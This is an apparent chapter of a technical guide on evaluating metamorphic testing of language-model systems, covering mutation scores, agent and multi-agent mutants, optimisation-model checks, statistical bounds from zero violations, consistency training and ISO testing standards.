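| 1. The retriever matches keywords instead of meaning | Detected | Detected | – | – |
| 2. A smaller model replaces the usual one | Detected | Detected | – | – |
| 3. The prompt has no time limit | – | – | Detected | – |
| 4. The time limit is 90 days instead of 60 | – | – | – | – |
| 5. The prompt contains the wrong returns address | – | – | – | – |

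The set detects three of the five mutants, a score of 60%. The later claim combined with either paraphrasing or back-translation alone achieves the same score, so a tester with a tight budget could drop one of the two rewording relations.

For a larger table, the tester can find a small subset of relations by starting with the one that detects the most mutants. The tester then repeatedly adds the relation that detects the most of the remaining mutants, and stops when no relation detects any more. This subset isn't always the smallest possible, but it's usually close.

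The undetected mutants are often more useful than the score. Mutant 4 survives because 10 days is within both limits and 100 days is outside both. If the tester changes the dates to 59 and 61 days ago, the mutant grants both refunds and violates the relation, so the score rises to 80% without a new relation. Mutant 5 survives because it gives the same wrong address in every reply and all four relations compare only the decision. A test that checks for the correct address would be simpler than another relation.

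The change of name detects none of the five mutants because none of them makes the decision depend on a name. If the tester added a mutant whose prompt was stricter with foreign-sounding names, this relation would probably be the only one to detect it. A mutation score therefore depends on which faults the tester thought of.

### Where to put the faults

In ordinary software, a mutant is usually a small change to the source code, such as a plus sign replaced with a minus. Much of what determines a language-model system's behaviour lies outside its code. Bhardwaj's AgentAssay has 12 mutation operators, or types of change, for four parts of an agent:

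| Part | AgentAssay's changes | A possible mutant of the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Replace a word with a synonym, reorder the instructions, add distracting text, delete an instruction | The prompt no longer says that refunds need proof of purchase |
| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the list, add misleading information to a description | The description of the refund tool says it only checks whether a refund is possible |
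| Model | Swap in a comparable model, or an older or weaker version | Last year's model answers the complaints |
| Context | Cut it short, add irrelevant passages, reorder the passages | The assistant receives only the first half of the policy |

The changes to the context imitate some retrieval faults but don't alter the retriever. A tester can also mutate the retriever itself, for instance by making it skip the best match.

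Changing the model's weights is another option. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) that the earlier tools DeepMutation and MuNN mutated neural networks by altering their weights, internal signals or training data. A team that rents a commercial model can't do this and can only swap the whole model. A swap changes many behaviours at once, so detecting it shows little about which faults the relations can find. Bhardwaj recommends changing one component per mutant for a similar reason.

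Mutation analysis also multiplies the number of test runs. With 100 source inputs and 36 relations that each make one follow-up input, every mutant needs 3,700 runs. Fifty mutants need 185,000, not counting repeats. Bhardwaj calculates that using 30% of the operators and halving the runs with a sequential test would cut the total by 85%. The score would then cover only the kinds of fault that the remaining operators produce.

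### Harmless changes that count as faults

One of AgentAssay's prompt mutations changes "Summarize the document" to "Condense the document". Mutation analysis treats this rewording as a fault that good tests should detect, whereas a metamorphic test treats such a rewording as a harmless edit that should preserve the output's meaning. Metamorphic tests usually change the user's input and mutations usually change the system, but AgentAssay uses reordering the tools and reordering the documents as both metamorphic relations and mutations. These edits must not change the result when used as metamorphic relations, but when used as mutations they raise the score if the tests detect a change.

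The mutation score can reward a team for having a fragile agent. Suppose a tester makes ten mutants, four by deleting important instructions and six by rewording or reordering things that shouldn't matter. The tests detect three of the four deletions. If the agent is robust, the six harmless changes have no effect, so they are excluded as equivalent mutants and the score is 3/4, or 75%. If the agent is fragile and reacts to all six, and the same tests detect this, the score rises to 9/10, or 90%.

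Bhardwaj expects a well-designed agent to tolerate synonyms and reordering but to react when an instruction is removed. The score's formula counts every detection as a success, so it doesn't measure how well the tests distinguish meaningful changes from meaningless ones, although Bhardwaj argues that it does.

It is better to sort the changes before running any tests. The tester can treat a change that shouldn't matter as an invariance relation and report its violation rate, and count a change that breaks a requirement as a mutant. Some changes are hard to classify, such as replacing "Summarize" with "Condense", which might reasonably produce a shorter text.

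### Deciding whether the relations detected a mutant

For a deterministic program, one violation is enough to detect a mutant, because the original satisfies the relation every time. The outputs of language models vary from run to run. In the LLMORPH study, roughly 9% of the groups that passed once would have failed on a second run. With 100 such groups, even an exact copy of the system would almost certainly violate the relation in at least one and be counted as a detected mutant.

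The tester therefore has to compare violation rates. Suppose the original version violates the paraphrase relation in 17% of groups, and a fault raises the rate to 27%. The tester needs about 290 groups on each version to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, according to the sample-size formula that AgentAssay uses.

AgentAssay counts a mutant as detected if any one of three things happens in any test scenario:

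1. The verdict changes, for example from "pass" to "fail".
2. The pass rates differ by at least a chosen minimum, and the difference is statistically significant.
3. The distribution of the outputs, or of features such as the tools called, differs significantly.

Each added scenario is another chance of a false detection, so the significance threshold needs the same kind of correction as when a tester runs many relations.

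Under the third condition, the relations also get credit for faults they can't reveal. Suppose a mutant refuses every refund. Its outputs differ sharply from the original's, so AgentAssay would count it as detected. But the mutant gives each complaint the same answer as its paraphrase, so it never violates the paraphrase relation. Comparing a mutant with the original is a differential test, which works only if the team already has a version it trusts. To judge a set of relations, the tester should count only the mutants that raise a violation rate.

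An easy safeguard is to include several unchanged copies among the mutants without telling whoever analyses the results. Any unchanged copy reported as faulty is a false detection, and the share of copies reported this way shows how much of the score could come from chance.

### Mutants that make no difference

Deleting "Be polite" from the prompt may change nothing a customer would notice, because the model is polite anyway. Leaving such mutants in the calculation lowers the score even though there was no fault to detect, but the score will be too high if the tester removes too many.

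Suppose the relations detect 60 of 100 mutants, and 20 of the other 40 are equivalent. The correct score is 60/80, or 75%. Counting the equivalent mutants as well gives 60/100, or 60%. Assuming that every undetected mutant is equivalent gives 60/60, or 100%. Under that assumption, any set of relations that detects at least one mutant would score 100%.

No program can reliably identify every equivalent mutant, so testers rely on samples. AgentAssay treats a mutant as equivalent if a set number of runs shows no significant difference from the original. As Bhardwaj acknowledges, this can misclassify mutants with subtle faults as equivalent and inflate the score. A tester who does fewer runs will miss more differences and remove more mutants, which may raise the score.

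In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues (a different team from Drowzee's) compared each mutant with the original on 1,000 inputs. A sample of that size has about a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one input in 1,000.

For language models, the strict definition is also hard to apply. Bhardwaj calls a mutant equivalent only if its outputs have exactly the same distribution as the original's for every input. Almost any change to a prompt shifts some token probabilities slightly, so few prompt mutants would qualify, although many make no practical difference. People can read a sample of the undetected mutants and decide which ones matter. The tester can also report the score with no mutants removed, which gives a lower limit.

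### Mutants of multi-agent workflows

Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested whether common kinds of test suite would detect faults in multi-agent workflows. In one of their examples, a customer-service system, a first agent passes each request either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that changes seat bookings. The agent that answers questions is not allowed to change seats. If a developer accidentally lifts this restriction, customers will still get correct answers to most requests, so an ordinary test of task success may pass.

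They defined 14 operators in four families, which alter the hand-offs between agents, the tools, the restrictions, or the agents and their instructions. They applied these to ten workflows built with OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. They capped the number of mutants per operator, which left 1,084 to test. The full experiment took 29,601 agent runs, all with GPT-4.1 mini, which is now an old model.

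The study used three criteria for detection. The structural criterion is a change in which tools the agents call, which calls the system blocks or which hand-offs take place. The outcome criterion is a change in the order of the steps or in whether the agent completes the task. The safety criterion is a tool call by the mutant that the original forbids. Each test prompt ran three times on the mutant, and at least two runs had to meet the criterion.

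The table shows the share of detectable mutants that each suite caught. The number of detectable mutants is in brackets.

| Test suite | Structure (983) | Outcome (1,010) | Safety (177) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt for every agent, tool permission, restriction and hand-off | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents within two hand-offs of the start, and their tools | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| One or two prompts per agent | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
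| A random 10% of the prompts in the full suite | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |

Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that the full suite scores 100% by definition, because they counted a mutant as detectable only if the full suite's prompts could detect it. If all 1,084 mutants counted, the full suite would score 91% on the structural criterion and the best of the smaller suites 65%. The gap is still wide, but part of it may come from suite size, since the full suite has 403 prompts and the random one has about 40. The study doesn't include a random suite large enough for a fair comparison.

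Random variation may also have made the full suite look better. If an unchanged workflow departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs, it will do so in at least two runs out of three about 10% of the time. Judging by the total number of runs, each mutant probably received about nine prompts from the full suite. With nine prompts, an unchanged workflow would have a 63% chance of counting as detected at least once. A smaller suite has fewer prompts, so the chance would be lower. Kahani and Bagherzadeh don't report how often an unchanged workflow met their criteria.

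By the outcome criterion, the three smaller suites had the most trouble on average with these six changes:

| Change | Range across the three smaller suites |
|---|---|
| Remove a restriction without granting permission | 19–28% |
| Delete an agent's instructions | 27–38% |
| Make a tool return errors | 11–73% |
| Add an unnecessary hand-off | 49–55% |
| Redirect a hand-off to a different agent | 39–68% |
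| Turn a restriction into a permission | 49–62% |

The low detection rate for removed restrictions is hard to interpret. Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that the tool stays unavailable after this change because nothing grants access to it. But they attribute the low rate to agents rarely taking a forbidden action even once it is allowed. None of the 126 mutants of this type made a forbidden call. If the tool does stay unavailable, missing this change may be harmless.

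Of the 126 mutants in which a restriction became a permission, 116 made a forbidden call on at least one prompt. The full suite found these calls because it includes, for each restriction, a prompt that asks the agent to break it. Metamorphic tests also need such prompts among their source inputs. If every source input is a permitted request, paraphrasing those inputs is unlikely to show that the agent would now carry out a forbidden one. A set of sound relations can therefore score badly because of its source inputs.

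None of the four suites uses metamorphic relations, so the scores describe test suites in general. Kahani and Bagherzadeh call their structural criterion similar in spirit to a metamorphic relation because it compares two related runs. But the criterion changes the system instead of the input and relies on the original workflow as a reference.

### Mutants of scientific programs

Li and colleagues scored sets of metamorphic relations on 12 short scientific programs, not on language models. The programs included a simulation of heat flow and a logistic regression, and each took one number and returned one number. The relations checked five kinds of property, such as whether a quantity stays constant when it should or whether a result converges as the calculation becomes finer.

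They argue that ordinary code mutations rarely represent the mistakes that break such properties. They therefore had three language models write mutants designed to break each property. One mutant replaced the determinant of a matrix with the sum of its diagonal entries, and another raised a model's noise setting from 0.0001 to 0.1. Of the 292 mutants, only 15 (5.14%) matched any of the 1,250 that a standard mutation tool produced.

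The semantic mutation score applies the usual formula to these mutants. It averaged 27.5% when the mutants targeted the property the relations checked, and 6.1% when they targeted a different one. The relations detected nothing in 45 of the 60 combinations tested, including every combination for three of the 12 programs.

Before the experiment, Li and colleagues registered four hypotheses, and all four failed. The table gives their main criteria.

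| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| At least four of the five mutation types produce five or more non-equivalent mutants on at least nine programs | Only one type did |
| Relations score much better on the mutants they target, with a Cliff's delta of at least 0.474 | 0.314 |
| The advantage appears in all four classes of program and is similar in size | It appeared in three, and its size varied widely |
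| On average, at most 20% of detections have a suspect cause, such as a numerical tolerance | 79.1% |

Cliff's delta is the probability that a randomly chosen targeted combination scores higher than a randomly chosen untargeted one, minus the probability that it scores lower. Its 95% interval ran from 0.014 to 0.622, so the true advantage could be anywhere from negligible to large.

The fourth result probably looks worse than it is. A combination with no detections has no causes to classify, but the average seems to count it as 100% suspect. If so, the 45 combinations with no detections contribute 75 of the 79.1 percentage points, and the other 15 average about 16%, which is within the predicted limit.

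Li and colleagues maintain that the failures don't invalidate the metric. This is true of the formula, since an experiment can't refute a definition. But the results provide little evidence that the score can distinguish an adequate set of relations from an inadequate one. They do support Li and colleagues' narrower suggestion that, when relations miss a type of fault, testers add a relation for the property that the fault breaks instead of generating more mutants of the same type.

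### Choosing relations without mutants

A tester who lacks the resources for mutation analysis can check how much the relations' violations overlap. Suppose three relations are each applied to 200 complaints. Paraphrasing produces violations on 34 complaints and back-translation on 32, with 26 in common. Negation produces violations on 20, of which five are also in the paraphrase list and the other 15 are in neither list. After paraphrasing, negation adds those 15 complaints and back-translation adds only six, so it makes sense to run negation second.

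This ordering uses results the tester already has, but it counts false alarms as faults, so a relation that often changes the meaning of its inputs will seem to find many problems that the others miss. The tester should first check a sample of each relation's violations and count only the real faults. The ordering also undervalues relations that guard against future faults. In the refund example, the later claim would produce no violations while the time limit was still in the prompt.

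Testers can use diversity to choose relations before running any tests, as Giramata and colleagues did when ordering fairness relations. Li and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Xie and colleagues that measures the diversity of a whole set of relations from their features.

The diversity of a set of relations is only an indirect guide to the faults it detects. Paraphrasing and back-translation use different techniques but detected the same mutants in the refund example. Moving the purchase date from 10 to 100 days ago looks almost the same as moving it from 59 to 61, but only the second change detects the wrong time limit.

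Coverage measures how much of the system the tests exercise. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 measure by Ba and colleagues that counts the parts of a program's code that run differently for the source and follow-up inputs. This measure suits ordinary software better than a language model, because a model processes a complaint and its paraphrase with largely the same code. It could still help test the code around the model, such as the part that decides when to contact a manager.

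For agents, Bhardwaj defines five kinds of coverage:

- Tool coverage is the share of the available tools that the tests call. If the tests call three tools out of ten, it is 30%.
- Path coverage is the number of different sequences of actions observed, divided by an estimate of how many are possible.
- State coverage rises with the number of different situations the agent reaches, such as an empty basket or a disputed payment.
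- Boundary coverage is the share of extreme values tested, such as a refund of zero.
- Model coverage is the share of the supported language models that the tests use.

The estimate for path coverage comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. If the tests reveal d paths, of which f₁ occur once and f₂ occur twice, the estimated total is:

d + f₁² / (2f₂)

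If the tests reveal 20 paths, of which eight occur once and four occur twice, the estimated total is 20 + 64/8 = 28, so path coverage is about 71%. AgentAssay combines the five measures by multiplying them and taking the fifth root, so overall coverage is zero if any of them is zero.

High coverage doesn't mean the tests will detect a fault, as Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out. A test may call the refund tool every time without checking the amount. Li and colleagues compared a form of coverage with the mutation score on their 12 programs and found a correlation of 0.16. The 95% interval ran from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong positive or negative correlation. Low coverage is still useful to know about, because the tests can't reveal a fault in a tool they never call.

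### Do seeded faults resemble real ones?

A mutation score is useful only if relations that detect deliberate faults also detect accidental ones. Some evidence suggests that they do for ordinary programs. Kahani and Bagherzadeh cite a 2014 study in which Just and colleagues found that the mutation score was a useful stand-in for real-fault detection.

The usual explanation is the coupling effect, the idea that tests able to catch simple faults will also catch most complicated ones. Bhardwaj uses it to derive a minimum probability of detecting a real regression (a change that makes the agent worse):

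P(detection) ≥ τ × (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀))

Here τ is the mutation score, δ is the size of the regression's effect on the agent's behaviour, and δ₀ reflects the average effect of a single mutation. If the mutation score is 80% and δ equals δ₀, the minimum is about 51%.

The guarantee depends on the coupling effect, and Bhardwaj acknowledges that nobody has validated this assumption for agents at scale. His experiments included a configuration for mutation analysis, but the published results cover token use, costs and response times, and don't include mutation scores.

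The link between detecting seeded faults and detecting real ones may well be weaker for language models. A seeded fault is usually a single definite change, such as a missing instruction, while real faults can be more diffuse. For example, a provider's update might make the assistant slightly worse at reading dates, sarcasm and long messages at once. A model can also contain factual errors that nobody introduced deliberately, and deleting lines from a prompt doesn't reproduce them.

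The scientific programs allow a direct comparison of mutants and real defects. In a separate set of 34 cases, Li and colleagues compared relations designed for a specific property with generic ones from the literature. The specific relations detected more mutants, but only by about 10 percentage points. They detected all 30 real defects, while the generic and random relations missed most of them. Some simplified versions of the specific relations had similar mutation scores but often missed the real defect.

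The perfect result is weak evidence about real defects in general, because Li and colleagues included only cases that a relation of the right kind could detect. The more important finding is that two sets of relations with similar mutation scores can differ greatly in how well they detect the faults that matter, so a tester shouldn't choose between them based on a small difference in score.

In another of their examples, reasonable relations missed a real fault. A random-number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, always set the last binary digit of its 32-bit numbers to zero. The relations checked the average, the range and the shape of the distribution, and both the faulty and the corrected versions passed because the fault was too small to exceed the relations' tolerances. A check on the last binary digit distinguished the two versions.

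Teams can make mutants more realistic by recreating faults they have already had. Li and colleagues did this for some defects by running the library releases from before and after the repair. The shop could keep the old prompt that made the assistant promise free postage, and check that its relations still detect the fault. Such a collection is biased towards faults that someone noticed.

Language models also make enough mistakes to test relations without mutants. The tester labels a sample of source inputs, finds the ones the system answers wrongly, and makes the same kind of table as before, with wrong answers in place of mutants. If the system gets 40 of 200 complaints wrong and the relations together flag 24 of those 40, the set has detected 60% of the known errors.

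The tester also needs to know how often the relations flag correct answers. Each added relation increases the chance that at least one will flag a correct answer. A set that flags 60% of the wrong answers is informative if it flags 10% of the correct ones, but not if it flags 58%. This method covers only errors the system makes now, so the tester still needs mutants for faults that a later change could introduce, such as a missing refund limit.

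## Errors that relations miss and what a pass supports

A shop's assistant that answers "no" to every refund request satisfies every invariance relation, as does a classifier that always answers "neutral". A directional relation catches this fault if it requires the output to change. For example, the assistant's answer should become "yes" when a faulty kettle's purchase date moves from 100 days ago to 10 days ago. A system whose output never changes still satisfies a relation that only forbids a change in the wrong direction, such as "an insult must not raise the sentiment score".

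A system can even respond to every relevant edit and still be wrong every time. Suppose a system gives the wrong answer to every true/false question. It labels a false statement and all its faithful paraphrases "true", which satisfies the paraphrase relation, and labels the statement's negation "false", which satisfies the negation relation. Both relations compare the system's answers only with each other, and swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves every comparison unchanged. Checking one answer against a known correct label would expose the fault.

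### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Many models repeat a particular falsehood however the question is worded. For example, a model might always say that water boils at 100 °C in La Paz, which is about 3,600 metres above sea level. The correct figure is about 88 °C. A tester who doesn't know that figure can still use the directional relation that water boils at a lower temperature at higher altitudes. If the model also gives 100 °C for sea level, the two answers violate the relation.

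A wrong date is harder to expose because the model may use it consistently. If a model dates an 1848 treaty to 1847 and the tester asks how many years passed between the treaty and various later events, the answers will all agree as long as the model works them out from 1847. They will conflict only if the model learned a related fact separately, such as that the treaty dates from the same year as the French revolution of 1848. Otherwise the tester needs an outside source, such as Wikidata, which Drowzee uses.

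| Error that every paraphrase repeats | Test that exposes it | What the tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Water boils at 100 °C at any altitude | Raise the altitude and require a lower temperature | The direction of the effect |
| Summaries of complaints leave out the order date | Change the date and require the summary to change | That the date belongs in the summary |
| The refund limit is 90 days instead of 60 | Move the purchase from 59 to 61 days ago and require a refusal | The limit |
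| The treaty dates from 1847 | Compare the answer with a dated copy | The date |

To write the refund relation, the tester must already know the correct limit, so it needs as much outside knowledge as a labelled test.

### Relations with proofs

For some mathematical outputs, testers can prove that their relations are valid and which errors those relations miss. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, tested optimisation models that language models write from a description in words. An optimisation model states a goal, such as the lowest cost, and the constraints a plan must meet. A program called a solver then finds the best plan. A faulty optimisation model often runs without an error message and solves the wrong problem.

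Suppose a shop must deliver at least 100 kettles. A van trip costs £40 and carries 20 kettles, a courier trip costs £30 and carries 10, and the shop can make at most four van trips. The cheapest plan is four van trips and two courier trips, for £220. If the shop could make up to six van trips, every plan that was possible before would still be possible, so the lowest cost could not rise.

Suppose the language model mistakenly writes "at least four van trips". The solver chooses five van trips, for £200. When the tester raises the number from four to six, the cost rises to £240, so the tester can tell that the model is wrong without knowing the correct cost.

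The proof relies on the role the text gives each number. Raising a capacity, marked by "at most", can only add plans, while raising a requirement, marked by "at least", can only remove them. Li and Hai derived further relations in the same way. For example, if the shop can manage without vans, making van trips expensive enough must give the same result as banning them. If two kinds of transport have the same kinds of numbers and constraints, swapping all their numbers must leave the lowest cost unchanged.

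Li and Hai also proved that these relations cannot detect certain errors:

- **The whole objective is multiplied by a positive number.** A model might count every cost in pence instead of pounds. This is harmless, because the cheapest plan stays the same.
- **An extra constraint never affects the tested cases.** A needless limit of 1,000 trips would matter only if the shop needed far more trips than the tester tried.
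- **The model multiplies one number by a constant.** If it treats each courier as carrying ten times the stated load, costs still move in the right direction whenever the tester changes a single number.

Swapping the van and courier numbers can expose the last error. Suppose the shop has no limit on van trips, so vans and couriers are interchangeable. The faulty model chooses one courier trip for £30. After the swap, it chooses one courier trip for £40, although the cost should not have changed.

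To measure detection, Li and Hai made 6,947 mutants by putting single errors into 326 correct models. They ran the relations in two settings. In one, the tool could use a human-written formulation of the problem to decide which tests applied. In the other, it had only the faulty model and the roles of the numbers, as it would in practice. The table shows the share of mutants detected for seven of the eleven error types.

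| Error | With the human formulation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reverses a constraint | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Leaves out part of the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Leaves out a constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| Makes one number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Doubles the whole objective | 0% | 0% |
| Adds a redundant constraint | 0% | 0% |

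The abstract's 56.1% detection rate for core errors comes from the setting with the human formulation. Without that formulation, the rate works out to about 29% from the published figures. The tool then can't detect a missing constraint because it has no constraint to test.

None of the 326 correct models failed in either setting. An earlier kind of test flags a model if a drastic change to a capacity moves the result by less than 5%, and it flagged 54.9% of these correct models. A correct plan doesn't have to use up every capacity, so changing one may not move the result at all. Li and Hai prove that no threshold can fix this.

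The relations also caught some errors that labels can't. Of the mutants with detectable types of error, 1,321 happened to return the correct optimal value, and the relations detected 40.4% of these with the human formulation.

A language model acting as judge found more faults than the relations did but raised false alarms. On a smaller set of 132 mutants and 60 correct models, a majority vote of five answers from DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 93.2% of the mutants and flagged 11.7% of the correct models. The relations caught 47.7% of the mutants and flagged no correct models. It therefore makes sense to act on the relations' reports first and have people review the judge's.

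### How much carries over to language

The guarantee against false alarms weakens when a language model has to interpret the text. In a more realistic test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, read each problem, assigned the roles and wrote the optimisation models. The relations flagged 155 of the 562 optimisation models whose result matched the label. A language model reviewed the flagged cases, with people checking part of its work, and found real defects in about 36. In the rest, Qwen had usually given a number the wrong role, such as treating the load per trip as a capacity. The theorem still held, but the tool was testing a requirement that wasn't in the text.

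Most relations for language depend on this kind of interpretation. A tester can prove that reordering statements joined by "and" preserves what follows from them, or that "1.5 kg" equals "1,500 g". But a tester can't prove in the same way that a paraphrase preserves meaning, because no formal definition of "the same meaning" covers ordinary complaints. Even a proven relation needs a comparator that makes no mistakes.

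The limits on detection carry over much better. Li and Hai's proof about redundant constraints assumes only that a tester sees just the outputs for the tested inputs. Two systems that give the same outputs on those inputs get the same verdict, whatever they do on other inputs. For example, if an assistant invents refund rules only when customers write in Welsh, tests in English won't detect the error.

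Some undetectable errors are also more serious in language tasks than in planning. If a planner doubles every cost, the best plan stays the same, but if a language model swaps "true" and "false", every answer is wrong.

### What zero violations show

Suppose a tester picks 300 complaints at random, paraphrases each one once and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were v, the chance of this result would be (1 − v)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the upper bound:

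v = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The tester can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of groups. The bound rises if the test is less ideal:

| Situation, with no violations reported | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 300 independent groups and a perfect comparator | 1.0% |
| The comparator misses a quarter of true violations | 1.3% |
| 36 relations with 300 groups each, and all 36 bounds must hold together | 2.2% |
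| 30 complaints with ten paraphrases each, where a complaint fails on all ten or none | 9.5% |

If the comparator misses a quarter of violations, a true violation rate of v gives a reported rate of 0.75v. The test shows that the reported rate is below 1.0%, so v is below 1.0% / 0.75, or about 1.3%. The one-quarter estimate also needs evidence. If it comes from 40 known violations, of which the comparator missed 10, the true share missed could be as high as 41%, which would raise the bound on v to about 1.7%.

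The bound applies only to this relation, this version of the system and inputs like those sampled. It also depends on the rewriter, because paraphrases that change one word in each complaint are an easier test than the varied messages customers send.

When each question has exactly one correct answer, violations set a minimum for the error rate, as flips do in multiple-choice tests. They set no maximum, so an upper bound on violations doesn't limit errors. A model with no violations could still answer every question incorrectly.

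The share of wrong answers that a relation caught in an earlier study doesn't give a reliable maximum error rate for another model. If the relation caught 27%, dividing 1% by 0.27 would suggest that fewer than 4% of answers are wrong. But the other model may repeat its errors more consistently than the models in that study, especially if its developers trained it to be consistent, and the relation would then catch a smaller share of them.

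### When developers train on the relations

Terragni suggests targeted fine-tuning when the model itself causes a violation. One method is consistency training, which trains a model to give the same answer to an edited prompt as it gave to the original. It needs no labels because the model's answer to the original prompt is the target. If that answer is wrong, the model learns to repeat it.

Suppose an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to 100 complaints and to one paraphrase of each. Both answers are right for 70 complaints and both are wrong for 10. For the other 20 the answers disagree, with the answer to the original right in 12 cases and wrong in 8. If training makes the answer to each paraphrase match the answer to the original, the violation rate falls from 20% to zero. The share of wrong answers falls only from 20% to 18%, and the paraphrase test can no longer detect any of them.

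Consistency training can still improve a model. Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5-Turbo to reason the same way with and without a biasing feature in the prompt, such as a hint about which answer the user prefers. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the kind of bias used in training, but by an average of only 37% for other kinds. Testing only the trained kind would have exaggerated how far the improvement extends.

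*Bias Testing and Mitigation in Black Box LLMs using Metamorphic Relations* reports that models gave more safe answers after fine-tuning on bias-inducing questions and rewrites of them. But if the test questions come from the same relations as the training questions, the improvement could mean either that the model is less biased or that it has learned to recognise that style of question.

Developers should therefore keep some relations out of training. New complaints aren't enough, because the model may have learned how to handle the edit. Back-translation is also a poor choice if the training used paraphrases, since both reword the whole text. A better held-out set would include:

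- an unrelated invariance relation, such as a change of file format;
- a directional relation, in case the model has learned to ignore changes that matter, such as an added "not";
- rewrites from a different language model;
- a small labelled sample, which can reveal errors the model repeats consistently.

A relation stops being held out once developers use its results to choose between versions, even if no example of it enters the training data. Published relations are also risky, because a model's supplier may have trained on them. It's worth writing a few relations for the application and keeping them private.

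### What the standards require

Part 4 of the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2021), lists metamorphic testing among its techniques for designing tests from a specification. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (2024) calls it the only new testing method to enter an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard in two decades.

Part 11 of ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* series (2020) is a technical report that offers guidance on testing AI systems. It defines metamorphic testing as testing in which expected results are "extrapolated from previous actual results". If the earlier result is wrong, the expected result can be wrong too.

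Part 11 also reverses two common terms. It uses "false negative" for a reported failure where the system did nothing wrong, which most testers call a false positive. A team that cites it should define both terms.

Part 2 of the newer 42119 series on testing AI, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (November 2025), is a technical specification. It requires teams to follow the 29119 series for their test processes and documentation, and to determine how to treat the risks they have identified. Those risks guide the choice of tests, so a shop that fears inconsistent refund decisions could justify a paraphrase relation. Part 2 also describes repeating the initial model tests periodically as essential once a system is in use.

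ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* will also have a Part 8, on assessing the quality of generative systems that answer text prompts with text. That part would apply most directly to language models, but it was still under development in June 2026.

### Which claim a pass can support

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A metamorphic test that finds no violations can support a narrow claim in that argument. For example, the shop could write, "For complaints like those we received in September, paraphrasing changes this version's refund decision in less than 1.3% of cases, with 95% confidence."

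The claim rests on several assumptions, each of which needs its own evidence:

- The complaints are a random sample of those received in September.
- The paraphrases keep the meaning and vary as much as real messages do.
- The comparator misses no more than a quarter of violations.
- The developers did not train or tune the system on this relation.
- The model, prompt and settings in use are the ones the team tested.

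The result doesn't show that the refund decisions are correct. To test that, people could check the decisions on 300 randomly chosen complaints. If they found no errors, the same formula would put the error rate below about 1%, a much stronger claim from the same number of complaints. The metamorphic test is useful because it can cover many more complaints than most shops could afford to label. With no violations in 30,000 independent groups and a perfect comparator, the bound on the violation rate would fall to about 0.01%.

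Whether a bound is low enough depends on how many people use the system and how much an error would harm them. At 10,000 complaints a month and a violation rate of 1.3%, the refunds of about 130 customers could depend on how they worded their messages. A shop might accept that if staff review every refusal. A hospital would need a far lower bound for an assistant that advises on drug doses, along with direct evidence that the doses are correct.
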